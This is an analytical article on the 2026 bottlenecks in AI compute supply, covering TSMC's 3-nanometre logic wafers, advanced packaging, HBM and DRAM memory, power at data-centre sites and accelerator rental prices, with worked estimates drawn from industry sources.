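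The four designers' share of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, about 11% over the two years, is a more reliable figure. Epoch AI's wafer counts assume a single price for each process, and the research firm SemiAnalysis's counts of 3-nanometre wafers are 4–12% lower. An error of that size would raise the share only to about 12%, which is still small.

Logic was also a small part of the cost of making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic. Paying 50% more for every wafer would have raised their component costs by about 7%, so they could easily have afforded to outbid phone and laptop makers for more wafers.

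### The 3-nanometre shortage of 2026

Most accelerators sold in 2025 used the 5-nanometre family of processes, while phones and laptops took most of the 3-nanometre output. In 2026 the big designers moved to 3 nanometres together. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do Nvidia's new Vera processor and the network chips that connect its accelerators. Some HBM stacks also have a 3-nanometre base. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI agents had revived demand for ordinary processors, which compete with accelerators for the same advanced wafers.

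In March, SemiAnalysis analysts Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures come from a single model, built by a firm that sells forecasts of chip production. They are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 11%, which is the share of all 3- and 5-nanometre wafers used for accelerators. SemiAnalysis also counts processors and network chips, and divides by 3-nanometre wafers alone.

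A rough conversion makes the two percentages comparable. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 1.2 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, and 60% of that is about 700,000. Epoch AI put the world total for 3 and 5 nanometres that year at 3.8 million wafers, so 700,000 would be about 18%, not counting the Blackwell chips that Nvidia still makes on the older process. AI's share of all advanced logic has probably doubled or a little more, far less than the fivefold jump the percentages suggest. The shortage is severe mainly because the new demand is concentrated on one process.

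TSMC's newer figures can't confirm the 60% because they break down revenue by process and by type of product separately. The 3-nanometre process rose from 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third. High-performance computing, which includes AI but also ordinary servers and PCs, rose from 61% of all revenue to 68%, while smartphones fell from 26% to 21%. These changes fit the SemiAnalysis model. But smartphone revenue still grew by 10% in the third quarter, partly because some phone chips are moving to 2 nanometres, so phone makers have not yet lost much business.

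Phones are the obvious place to look for spare wafers. Rising memory prices make phones dearer, and Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to sell fewer of them and give up part of their allocation. They put smartphones' share of 3-nanometre production in 2026 at 437,000 wafers. If 5% of these went to AI:

437,000 × 0.05 ≈ 21,900 wafers → about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs

The same wafers would make about 0.3 million of Google's TPUs instead. Moving 25% would free 109,000 wafers, enough for about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs. AI already uses about 700,000 wafers, so a 5% shift would add about 3% and a 25% shift about 16%.

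The Rubin figures imply about six GPUs per wafer, a third of the 19 that the die size suggests. SemiAnalysis may be including the processors and network chips that go with each GPU, or it may assume that many dies fail. Either way, the estimate looks cautious for the GPUs alone.

Extra logic chips are useful only if memory and packaging supplies also grow. A Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 100,000 of them would need about 29 million gigabytes, or 0.7% of the HBM demand that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026. The larger shift would need nearly 5%, which would be hard to obtain when all three makers have effectively sold out.

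SemiAnalysis judged in March that packaging was tight but easing, and that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer output could fill. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packaging as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB, Intel's rival packaging technology, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt, because it would let customers finish more of the wafers they buy from TSMC. Suppliers rarely welcome a competitor's product unless they need it, so packaging was probably a real limit that summer, alongside 3-nanometre logic.

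The packaging shortage should be quicker to relieve than the logic chip shortage, since specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor can also do some of the packaging. By October TSMC had signed an agreement with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for help with packaging. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and that TSMC would ensure enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

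### Clean rooms, then machines

Fabs make chips in clean rooms, where the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a die. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC can't start more 3-nanometre wafers because it lacks clean-room space. It can't install machines until a clean room is ready, and Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build. Developing a new process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volumes takes five to seven years.

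Once the hall is ready, TSMC needs EUV machines. ASML sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). On 14 October ASML warned that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). It had already planned a 30% expansion for 2028, which it may now enlarge. Some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030 (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026).

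ASML profits if its customers believe its machines are scarce, but chipmakers are willing to order three or four years ahead, which suggests they do believe it. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the quarter, so TSMC competes for production slots with them as well as with Samsung's and Intel's logic businesses.

In July, TSMC's Huang foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion because it plans with equipment suppliers well ahead. In October he repeated this reassurance but acknowledged that machine supply was tight. Clean rooms are therefore the likelier limit on logic chips in 2026 and 2027, and machine supply could become the limit in 2028, when many of the new clean rooms are due to be ready.

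Shortages of cheaper parts and test equipment can also delay accelerators. Wei said in July that machines for testing finished chips and power-management chips, which regulate the electricity inside a server, were both in short supply. TSMC makes its power-management chips on decades-old processes.

In the meantime, TSMC is getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. It is converting 5-nanometre machines in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to 3-nanometre work and moving some production steps to other fabs. SemiAnalysis expected this to push 3-nanometre output above the lines' nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines print more wafers, and strong demand for them pushed its third-quarter service revenue about €400 million above forecast.

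### Why TSMC built cautiously

Cloud companies began to spend far more on data centres soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, according to *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. It did not pass its 2022 level until 2025, when it rose 37% to $41 billion. Because a fab takes two to three years to build, the low spending in 2023 and 2024 is much of the reason for the shortage in 2026.

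TSMC had good reasons to be careful. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, so they don't fall when orders do. A fab that opens when demand is weak loses money and drives down prices at other fabs. In January Wei admitted he was nervous about spending $52–56 billion in a year, and warned that a careless investment would be a "big disaster".

Customers' forecasts are a poor guide to how much to build. Wei believes that each customer gives him an honest number, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several cloud companies may each plan on winning the same business, so adding up their plans counts it more than once. TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks whether its customers' customers will have buildings, racks and electricity ready when the chips arrive.

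Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution about adding capacity shifts the risk to the cloud companies, which lose revenue when they can't get chips. It argues that only the threat of losing orders to Samsung or Intel will get TSMC to build more. TSMC has since raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, and its CEO, C.C. Wei, says he always takes competition into account. But he gave growing demand as the main reason for the increase and the rising price of machines as another, so part of the extra money won't add capacity.

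TSMC's competitors can't do much about the present shortage. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to adopt a new manufacturer's process and reach high volumes. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Stratechery, which argues that customers should support TSMC's rivals, also says that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's chips, though Tesla is having TSMC make them as well. Elon Musk also plans a large fab in Texas called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use part of the fab, on condition that TSMC runs production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

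TSMC has also chosen not to charge as much as the shortage would allow. Wei said in July that he would not raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 62% at the end of 2025, whereas Wei put one memory maker's at 86%. Comparing logic and memory prices would therefore make logic look less scarce than it is, and the queue for wafers is a better sign of the shortage.

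### When supply might meet demand

In January 2026 Wei expected that year's spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and he hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028–2029. In June he told reporters that demand had outstripped TSMC's supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he called the gap "very big" and expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then. On the October call TSMC said demand still exceeded supply and gave no date for when supply would catch up.

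Its building plans have grown in the meantime. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but it broke with that practice for 3 nanometres in April, as TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records. In October it added another fab and brought the Arizona one slightly forward:

| New 3-nanometre fab | Mass production due |
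|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, United States | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

New fabs start slowly, so only the first two can add much output before 2028, and the Arizona one will have only a few months of production in 2027. TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, which will free 3-nanometre capacity for other customers as phone makers move to the newer process. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs, including packaging plants, under way worldwide.

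TSMC had spent $40.6 billion of its 2026 budget by the end of September. To reach the bottom of its planned range, it must spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. A shortfall would be an early sign that machines or buildings were behind schedule.

The best available estimate from outside TSMC is similar to Wei's. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that leading chipmakers expected demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028. They based this on long-term commitments from their customers, so their forecast depends on the same AI spending plans that TSMC discounts. If cloud companies cut those plans, the shortage could end before most of the new fabs open.

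## Memory

Memory is now the most expensive part of an accelerator. The market-research firm TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM in Nvidia's Rubin would cost $6,900–12,700, compared with roughly $1,000 for its logic.

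### Why serving a model takes so much memory

An accelerator running a language model keeps the model's weights and KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The weights are the billions of numbers the model learned in training, and the KV cache stores partial results for every token in the conversation so far. The accelerator reads both for every new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, as Patel, Xie and Bennett explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025).

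The speed at which memory delivers data, its bandwidth, therefore limits how many rounds of tokens the chip can write per second. Its capacity limits how many users can share a round, and sharing is what makes the service affordable, because one reading of the weights serves everyone in the group. Take a chip with 192 GB of HBM that delivers 8,000 GB per second, as in Nvidia's GB200, and an invented model whose weights fill 100 GB. That leaves 92 GB for users' caches:

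| Cache per user | Users at once | Data read per round | Rounds per second | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 92 | 192 GB | 42 | 3,800 |
| 10 GB | 9 | 190 GB | 42 | 380 |

Making conversations ten times as long cuts the chip's output to a tenth, even if its processing units have capacity to spare. Real services spread a model over many chips, and many models read only some of their weights for each token, so the actual numbers differ. Longer conversations still reduce output, though, and this is one reason agents, which work with long contexts, need so much memory.

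For decades, processors' calculating speed has grown faster than the rate at which memory can supply them with data. According to *Total Recall*, by the investment bank William Blair, calculating speed has tripled every two years while DRAM bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold. At those rates, calculating speed grows about 240-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 10-fold. Some designers avoid high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by using SRAM, which is very fast but holds little data for its size. Nvidia agreed a $20 billion licensing deal with one of them, Groq, according to Alderson's January 2026 blog post *The coming AI compute crunch*.

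### How makers build HBM

HBM gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection. More than 1,000 wires join each stack to the logic beside it, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so accelerators need an interposer. The stacks must also sit right against the logic die, where only two of the four edges are free. Because this limits the space for stacks, makers add capacity by making them taller.

They start with wafers of DRAM, much like those for ordinary memory. Machines etch vertical holes through each die and fill them with metal, so that power and data can pass between layers. Other machines grind the wafer thin and bond eight or twelve dies on top of a base die. One bad bond can spoil a whole stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, then:

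0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of eight-layer stacks work, and 0.99¹² ≈ 89% of twelve-layer stacks

In practice taller stacks do worse than this, because small misalignments add up. According to Patel and colleagues, the machines that make and fill the holes are the main obstacle to converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM. Bonding machines have also been a weak point. Hanmi, a South Korean firm that supplied nearly all of them, withdrew its engineers from SK Hynix's fabs in April 2025 after SK Hynix bought from a rival. They returned after SK Hynix placed a small order.

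### What HBM takes from ordinary memory

A gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at three to one, rising with each generation. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Micron executive put it at more than three in June 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to approach four with HBM4. Part of the difference comes from the holes for vertical wiring, which take up space on HBM chips. One of SK Hynix's ordinary chips stored 85% more data per square millimetre than its HBM3, which accounts for a ratio of 1.85. Most of the rest probably comes from dies and stacks that fail.

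Suppose a maker moves 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and that an ordinary wafer holds 2,000 GB:

| | At 3 to 1 | At 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM lost | 200,000 GB | 200,000 GB |
| HBM gained | 66,700 GB | 50,000 GB |
| Fall in total memory | 133,300 GB | 150,000 GB |
| Rubin GPUs supplied | 230 | 170 |

The same wafers would have supplied about 16,700 phones with 12 GB each.

AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 GB, three times as much as the previous model, and serves two GPUs, so each GPU has 768 GB. HBM takes four times as much wafer space per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so a Rubin GPU's HBM uses the wafer space of another 1,152 GB. In total, one Rubin GPU uses as much DRAM manufacturing capacity as 160 phones.

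HBM therefore takes a much larger share of factory capacity than of output. The March 2026 figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up about 9% of the gigabytes buyers wanted that year. At a ratio of three to one, HBM would need 27 ÷ (27 + 91), or 23%, of the wafers. At four to one, it would need 28%.

### Prices and AI's share

According to Epoch AI, HBM rose from about half of the cost of an accelerator's components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The four big US designers spent some $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of the increase went to HBM. In the second half of 2025 they took nearly all the world's supply. US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers since December 2024, and the designers were moving to chips that need more memory, such as Nvidia's B300, which has 288 GB, about twice as much as the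 H200.

Big buyers purchase DRAM at contract prices, mostly negotiated each quarter. By TrendForce's figures, these rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, as IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* reported. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce's latest forecast is a rise of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% with HBM included, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Together, these figures mean that prices have nearly tripled since March. Another research firm, IDC, measured a much smaller rise of 47% for the second quarter, so the total increase is uncertain.

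Micron's quarterly revenue rose almost fivefold in a year, to $54.2 billion. The company had planned to ship only about 20% more memory in 2026, so nearly all the increase must have come from higher prices. Prices are now rising more slowly, but this is weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because nearly half of purchases fall under long-term contracts with price ceilings, and phone and PC makers can hardly pay more.

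High prices for ordinary DRAM have also made HBM less attractive to produce. Makers and customers agree on HBM prices about a year ahead, so by March 2026 ordinary DRAM was roughly as profitable as HBM, or more so. Chiam and colleagues expected customers would have to pay more to get extra HBM in 2027. Micron has since said its 2027 HBM prices are sharply higher.

Nvidia is reportedly considering memory stacks with eight layers instead of twelve for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. Each GPU would have a third less high-bandwidth memory, but the same supply of DRAM dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. A company would accept a worse chip, at a higher cost per gigabit, only if it expected memory to limit how many chips it could sell.

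Estimates of AI's share of memory vary with what they count. IDC says that AI orders and multi-year contracts tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which covered the firm's forecast of 2 December 2026. Some of those contracts may belong to buyers outside AI. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* gives data centres about 70% of 2026 output, but that includes ordinary servers. It also mentions reports that OpenAI secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, though OpenAI may buy much less.

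Memory could take a very large share of cloud companies' capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (August 2026) puts DRAM and flash storage at 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when it expects the total to be 50% higher. For every $100 spent in 2026, this implies that memory spending would rise from $47 to $102 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Companies that plan to install more chips and buildings are unlikely to spend less on them, so the 68% looks too high. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* puts memory at roughly 30% of data-centre investment in 2026.

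### Three cautious suppliers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM. There were about 20 sizeable makers in the mid-1990s, and *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) traces how repeated busts drove out the others. Windows computers needed about four times as much memory as their predecessors, prices soared in 1993 and 1994, and companies announced some 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996. Prices then fell by more than 60%. Gluts tend to last because makers keep finished fabs running as long as sales cover operating costs.

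After the bust of 2018–2019, the surviving memory makers preferred upgrading existing fabs to building new ones. They stayed cautious through the pandemic boom, when customers ordered two or three times what they needed. Upgrades still increase output, and Samsung's newest process gets about 70% more memory from a wafer than one of its older ones. But DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, whereas it once grew about 100-fold in ten years, so large increases in supply now require new clean rooms.

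A new memory fab now takes three to five years to build, up from 18–24 months, according to MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026). Micron's first Idaho fab should produce wafers in mid-2027, its second should open by the end of 2028, and its New York site should supply memory from 2030. In December 2025 the company planned to invest $20 billion in its 2026 financial year, but it spent $27.4 billion. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next financial year. Most of the increase will pay for clean rooms that become available from late 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*.

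Memory makers have enough money to expand. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the minimum it plans to invest in the whole year (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off investment gain. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and ASML machines. The makers could have started more fabs sooner, but any they start now won't add supply before about 2029.

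### What phones and PCs can release

Chiam and colleagues estimated in March how much memory a fall in sales of consumer devices would release. They compared the total directly with demand for HBM, and found that a 25% fall would free memory equal to nearly 80% of it. That overstates the help, because a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM makes only a third or a quarter of a gigabyte of HBM. The last column corrects for this:

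| Fall in device sales | Share of DRAM demand released | Share of 2026 HBM demand it could meet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 14% | 40–53% |

Even these figures assume that makers have the machines to convert the wafers.

IDC expects phone and PC shipments each to fall by about 14% in 2026, within the 10–15% that Chiam and colleagues expected, and to fall again in 2027. It expects phone shipments to drop from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, a 25% fall in two years. It expects PC shipments to fall by about 23% over the same period, to their lowest since 2005, and the average phone price to rise from $586 in 2026 to $682 in 2027. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects phone shipments to fall by only 6% in 2027, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

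Little of this is spare memory available to AI companies. Phone sales are falling largely because AI buyers have already outbid phone makers for memory, making it too expensive. The big memory makers had probably also allowed for a 10–15% fall when they planned their output. Sales of the cheapest phones, which need the least memory, are falling fastest. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

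### Does memory limit growth to 15 GW?

Alderson's post also popularised a much starker estimate from the bank Macquarie, that the current supply of DRAM can support only 15 GW of new AI data centres. The post cites a Macquarie note but gives neither the bank's working nor the period the figure covers. Alderson assumed 7.5 GW in each of 2026 and 2027.

Other published figures allow a rough check. One gigawatt supports about 290,000 accelerators that draw 1,400 watts each. Suppose each has 288 GB of HBM, at four to one, and 256 GB of ordinary DRAM, half of what Nvidia's Grace processor carries for two GPUs:

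290,000 × (288 × 4 + 256) GB ≈ 410 million GB of DRAM capacity per gigawatt

Fifteen gigawatts then need about 6 billion GB. TrendForce (2025) reported an estimate of 40 billion GB for world DRAM capacity in 2026, with AI using nearly 20%. So 15 GW would need about 15% of the world's DRAM, and AI's 20% would support about 20 GW. Macquarie's figure is reasonable for a single year if AI gets about a sixth of the supply, but Alderson spreads it over two years, which makes it too low. Epoch AI's totals are consistent with this, since they suggest growth from about 30 GW at the end of 2025 to roughly 45 GW in late 2026.

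The figure isn't a fixed limit either, because AI companies can take a larger share. Chiam and colleagues expected HBM demand of about 4.3 billion GB for 2026, enough to fill the accelerators for about 50 GW. Part of the gap between 50 GW and actual growth comes from orders that makers couldn't fill and stacks that won't reach data centres until 2027, and the rest comes from the roughness of all these estimates.

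### When the shortage might end

Forecasts made in the second half of 2026 differ by several years, as reports in The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* and 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* show, along with those by Ganglani and Mediasat:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | July | Shortage through 2028 |
| Micron | September | Supply tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026 |
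| SK Hynix | October | Shortage through 2030 |
| TrendForce | November | Contract prices fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 in a pessimistic case |
| IDC | December | No relief before the second half of 2028 |

Memory makers have predicted longer shortages as the boom has gone on. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM to be in short supply only through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*. Such forecasts help the makers by encouraging customers to sign long contracts and by reassuring investors. But investors are not convinced. In late October SK Hynix's shares were about 50% below their mid-year peak, despite record profits.

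The contracts are better evidence of demand than the forecasts. Micron has 26 long-term agreements, some running to 2031, under which customers must pay whether or not they take the memory. Customers have pledged $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. Buyers who ordered too much in 2021 could often cancel, but Micron's customers would lose their deposits if they did. They evidently expect to need the memory, though they could be wrong, as PC makers were in the 1990s.

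Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, thinks this boom is like the earlier ones, only bigger. "This too will pass," he told Fortune (2026) in May. TrendForce's base case is similar. It expects increases in ordinary DRAM prices to shrink through 2027, to between zero and 5% in each of the last two quarters. It then expects prices to fall from the first quarter of 2028, as manufacturers add capacity and server sales grow more slowly. Memory would still be expensive, because at the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, prices would rise by nearly a fifth during 2027 before they began to fall.

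TrendForce and SK Hynix may both be right, because prices can fall from a very high level while makers still can't supply everything customers would buy at the old prices. AI companies are more likely to get some relief in 2028, when much of the new capacity is due. Phone and PC buyers will probably wait longer, because IDC expects the new fabs to serve AI and other servers first.

The memory shortage could also ease without new fabs if demand weakens. TrendForce expects weaker demand partly because of limits on electricity, tighter US policy on data centres after the midterm elections, and the possibility that Nvidia might lend less to the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. If data centres can't get power, their owners will order less memory, and its price will fall even though AI computing is no easier to expand.

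## Which limit binds, and when

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined what could stop AI training runs from growing at their usual pace until 2030. It considered electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the delay in passing data around ever larger groups of chips). It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible in 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

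The forecast has fared well so far. Epoch AI expected companies to be able to build single sites of 1–5 GW by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site has reached about 1 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater should pass 2 GW in 2028. Epoch AI also named packaging and HBM as obstacles to making more accelerators, and both have since run short. It is too early to tell whether electricity will be scarcer than chips in 2030. The forecast was about the largest single training run, which a rich company can prioritise over its other work, so it did not address which shortage would limit the whole industry first.

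### The sequence since 2023

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a clear account of the years since in May 2026. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), packaging limited chip production in 2023, and power for data centres was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. Chip production then became the tightest limit in 2026 and would probably remain so for at least another year. Other evidence fills in the dates:

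| Period | Scarcest input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Advanced packaging | Four AI chip designers used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS output around the end of 2024 |
| Much of 2024 and 2025 | Power at US sites | Large cloud companies held chips they could not switch on |
| From mid-2025 | HBM | The same designers bought nearly the whole world's supply |
| First half of 2026 | 3-nanometre logic and memory | TSMC reportedly refused extra orders, and DRAM prices nearly doubled in one quarter |
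| July 2026 | Packaging again, alongside logic and memory | TSMC's chief executive said packaging was limiting customers' growth |
| October to December 2026 | Logic and memory, with power late at many US sites | TSMC still could not meet demand, while Amazon stored servers it could not power |

The change in logic-chip supply is the easiest to put a date on. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late 2025. Logic therefore can't have been the limit at the start of 2025.

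It is harder to say when packaging is the binding limit. SemiAnalysis described it as "tight but easing" in March 2026, but CNAS cites reports that a packaging shortage led analysts to cut their forecasts of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million. In August, *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures by the data vendor SEC-API.io, put the packaging shortfall at about 20%, falling to 10% by the end of the year. The shortage probably eased more slowly than SemiAnalysis expected because buyers were moving to larger packages.

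The sources disagree most about 2024 and 2025. CSIS argued in March 2025 that electricity was the binding constraint and that even access to the best chips was secondary, because the large cloud companies could not power the chips they already had. However, chip designers were using 99% of TSMC's packaging in the same quarter. CNAS agrees with CSIS about this period but cites only the CSIS report for the claim, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

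Both shortages can exist at once if different companies suffer from them. Take two invented companies:

| | Accelerators owned | Accelerators it can power | Accelerators running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Company B | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 160,000 | 160,000 | 120,000 |

There are enough chips and power in total, but a quarter of each lies idle. New chips add computing only if they go to A, and new power only if it goes to B. The companies could also trade, as Anthropic did when it rented capacity from SpaceX. A similar mismatch probably occurred in 2024 and 2025, when packaging limited how many accelerators the world received, while some of the largest American buyers had more than they could switch on.

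### Outbidding other buyers

AI companies can increase their use of an input much faster than its total supply grows, by taking it from other buyers. This works until they use nearly all of it. If AI has a share *s* of an input, its use can grow by a factor of 1/*s* before anyone has to produce more:

| Input | Share | Growth possible with no new supply |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 2025 | Over 90% | Less than 1.1-fold |
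| 3-nanometre wafers, 2026 (forecast) | Just under 60% | 1.7-fold |
| US electricity, 2023 (all data centres) | 4.4% | 23-fold |

The shares help to explain the order of the shortages. AI companies had almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM, so they soon reached the limit of total supply. The supply of logic wafers lasted longer because AI companies could take wafers from phone and laptop makers. But if AI's use of 3-nanometre wafers grows by 50% a year, a 1.7-fold margin lasts only about 15 months. After that, AI's use can grow only as fast as TSMC's production. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by about 5% to 9% a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), although the company now plans to concentrate its expansion on advanced processes.

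HBM has more room than its share suggests, because memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines, at the expense of phones and PCs.

By the same reasoning, the slowest-growing input need not set the limit. Stanford's classroom calculator uses yearly growth of 45% for chips, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, and so caps growth in AI computing at 15% a year. But sales of AI computing power have more than doubled each year since 2024, and AI's electrical capacity grew by about 50% in 2026, going by Epoch AI's totals. Those totals come from different methods, but that doesn't explain the gap between 50% and 15%. AI companies' electricity supply grew faster than the grid because they took a larger share of the grid's power and built their own generators.

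AI companies have room to keep adding power for some years. CSIS cites 80 GW of American data centres that could open by 2030 and would use about 800 TWh a year. That is 4.5 times what all US data centres used in 2023, but only a fifth of the country's total electricity use that year. AI companies could also outbid other buyers of gas turbines. GE Vernova, a leading maker, has sold most of its output through 2030, and according to SEC-API.io, only about 20% of that is for data centres.

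The argument is weaker for the grid connection at a particular site. A new connection can't be bought from existing supply as electricity can, because someone has to build the substation and lines, just as someone has to build a packaging line. AI companies can sometimes take over an old connection, as Anthropic did by leasing 401 MW for 20 years from TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, but such sites are limited. They also can't buy up all the spare electricity in a region without putting other customers at risk in peak hours. The national share of 4.4% doesn't show how little spare capacity is left in places like Northern Virginia, where CSIS expects 20 GW or more of data centres by 2030, equal to about 13% of all the capacity that PJM wants for 2028/29.

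### Rental prices

The hourly rent for an accelerator is the closest thing AI computing has to a market price. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier.

The rise has continued. By October, rents were 35% higher than in January for the H100, 160% higher for the H200 and 120% higher for the B200. Even the A100, from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports these figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn, a firm that tracks rents. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and gains from signs of strong demand, but other data show a similar rise for the B200. A different index put it at about $4.40 an hour in January, and EconoTimes' *B200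 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November, about 116% more.

The level of rents is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour across 36 listings, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. A chart that switched from the index to the listings would show a 29% jump even if the market had not changed.

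Rising rents establish that running accelerators are scarce, but they don't identify the missing input, because the rent pays for the chip, the building and the electricity together. The age of the chips is a better clue. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed up a customer for a 2020 chip until 2029. Leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so over six years:

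1.4⁶ ≈ 7.5

A megawatt of 2026 chips therefore does roughly 7.5 times as much computing as a megawatt of 2020 chips. An owner short of power, with plenty of new chips available, would want to replace the old ones. CoreWeave plans to keep its old chips, which suggests that new ones are hard to get or too expensive. In November, new orders for Nvidia's B300 took 26–40 weeks to arrive, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times.

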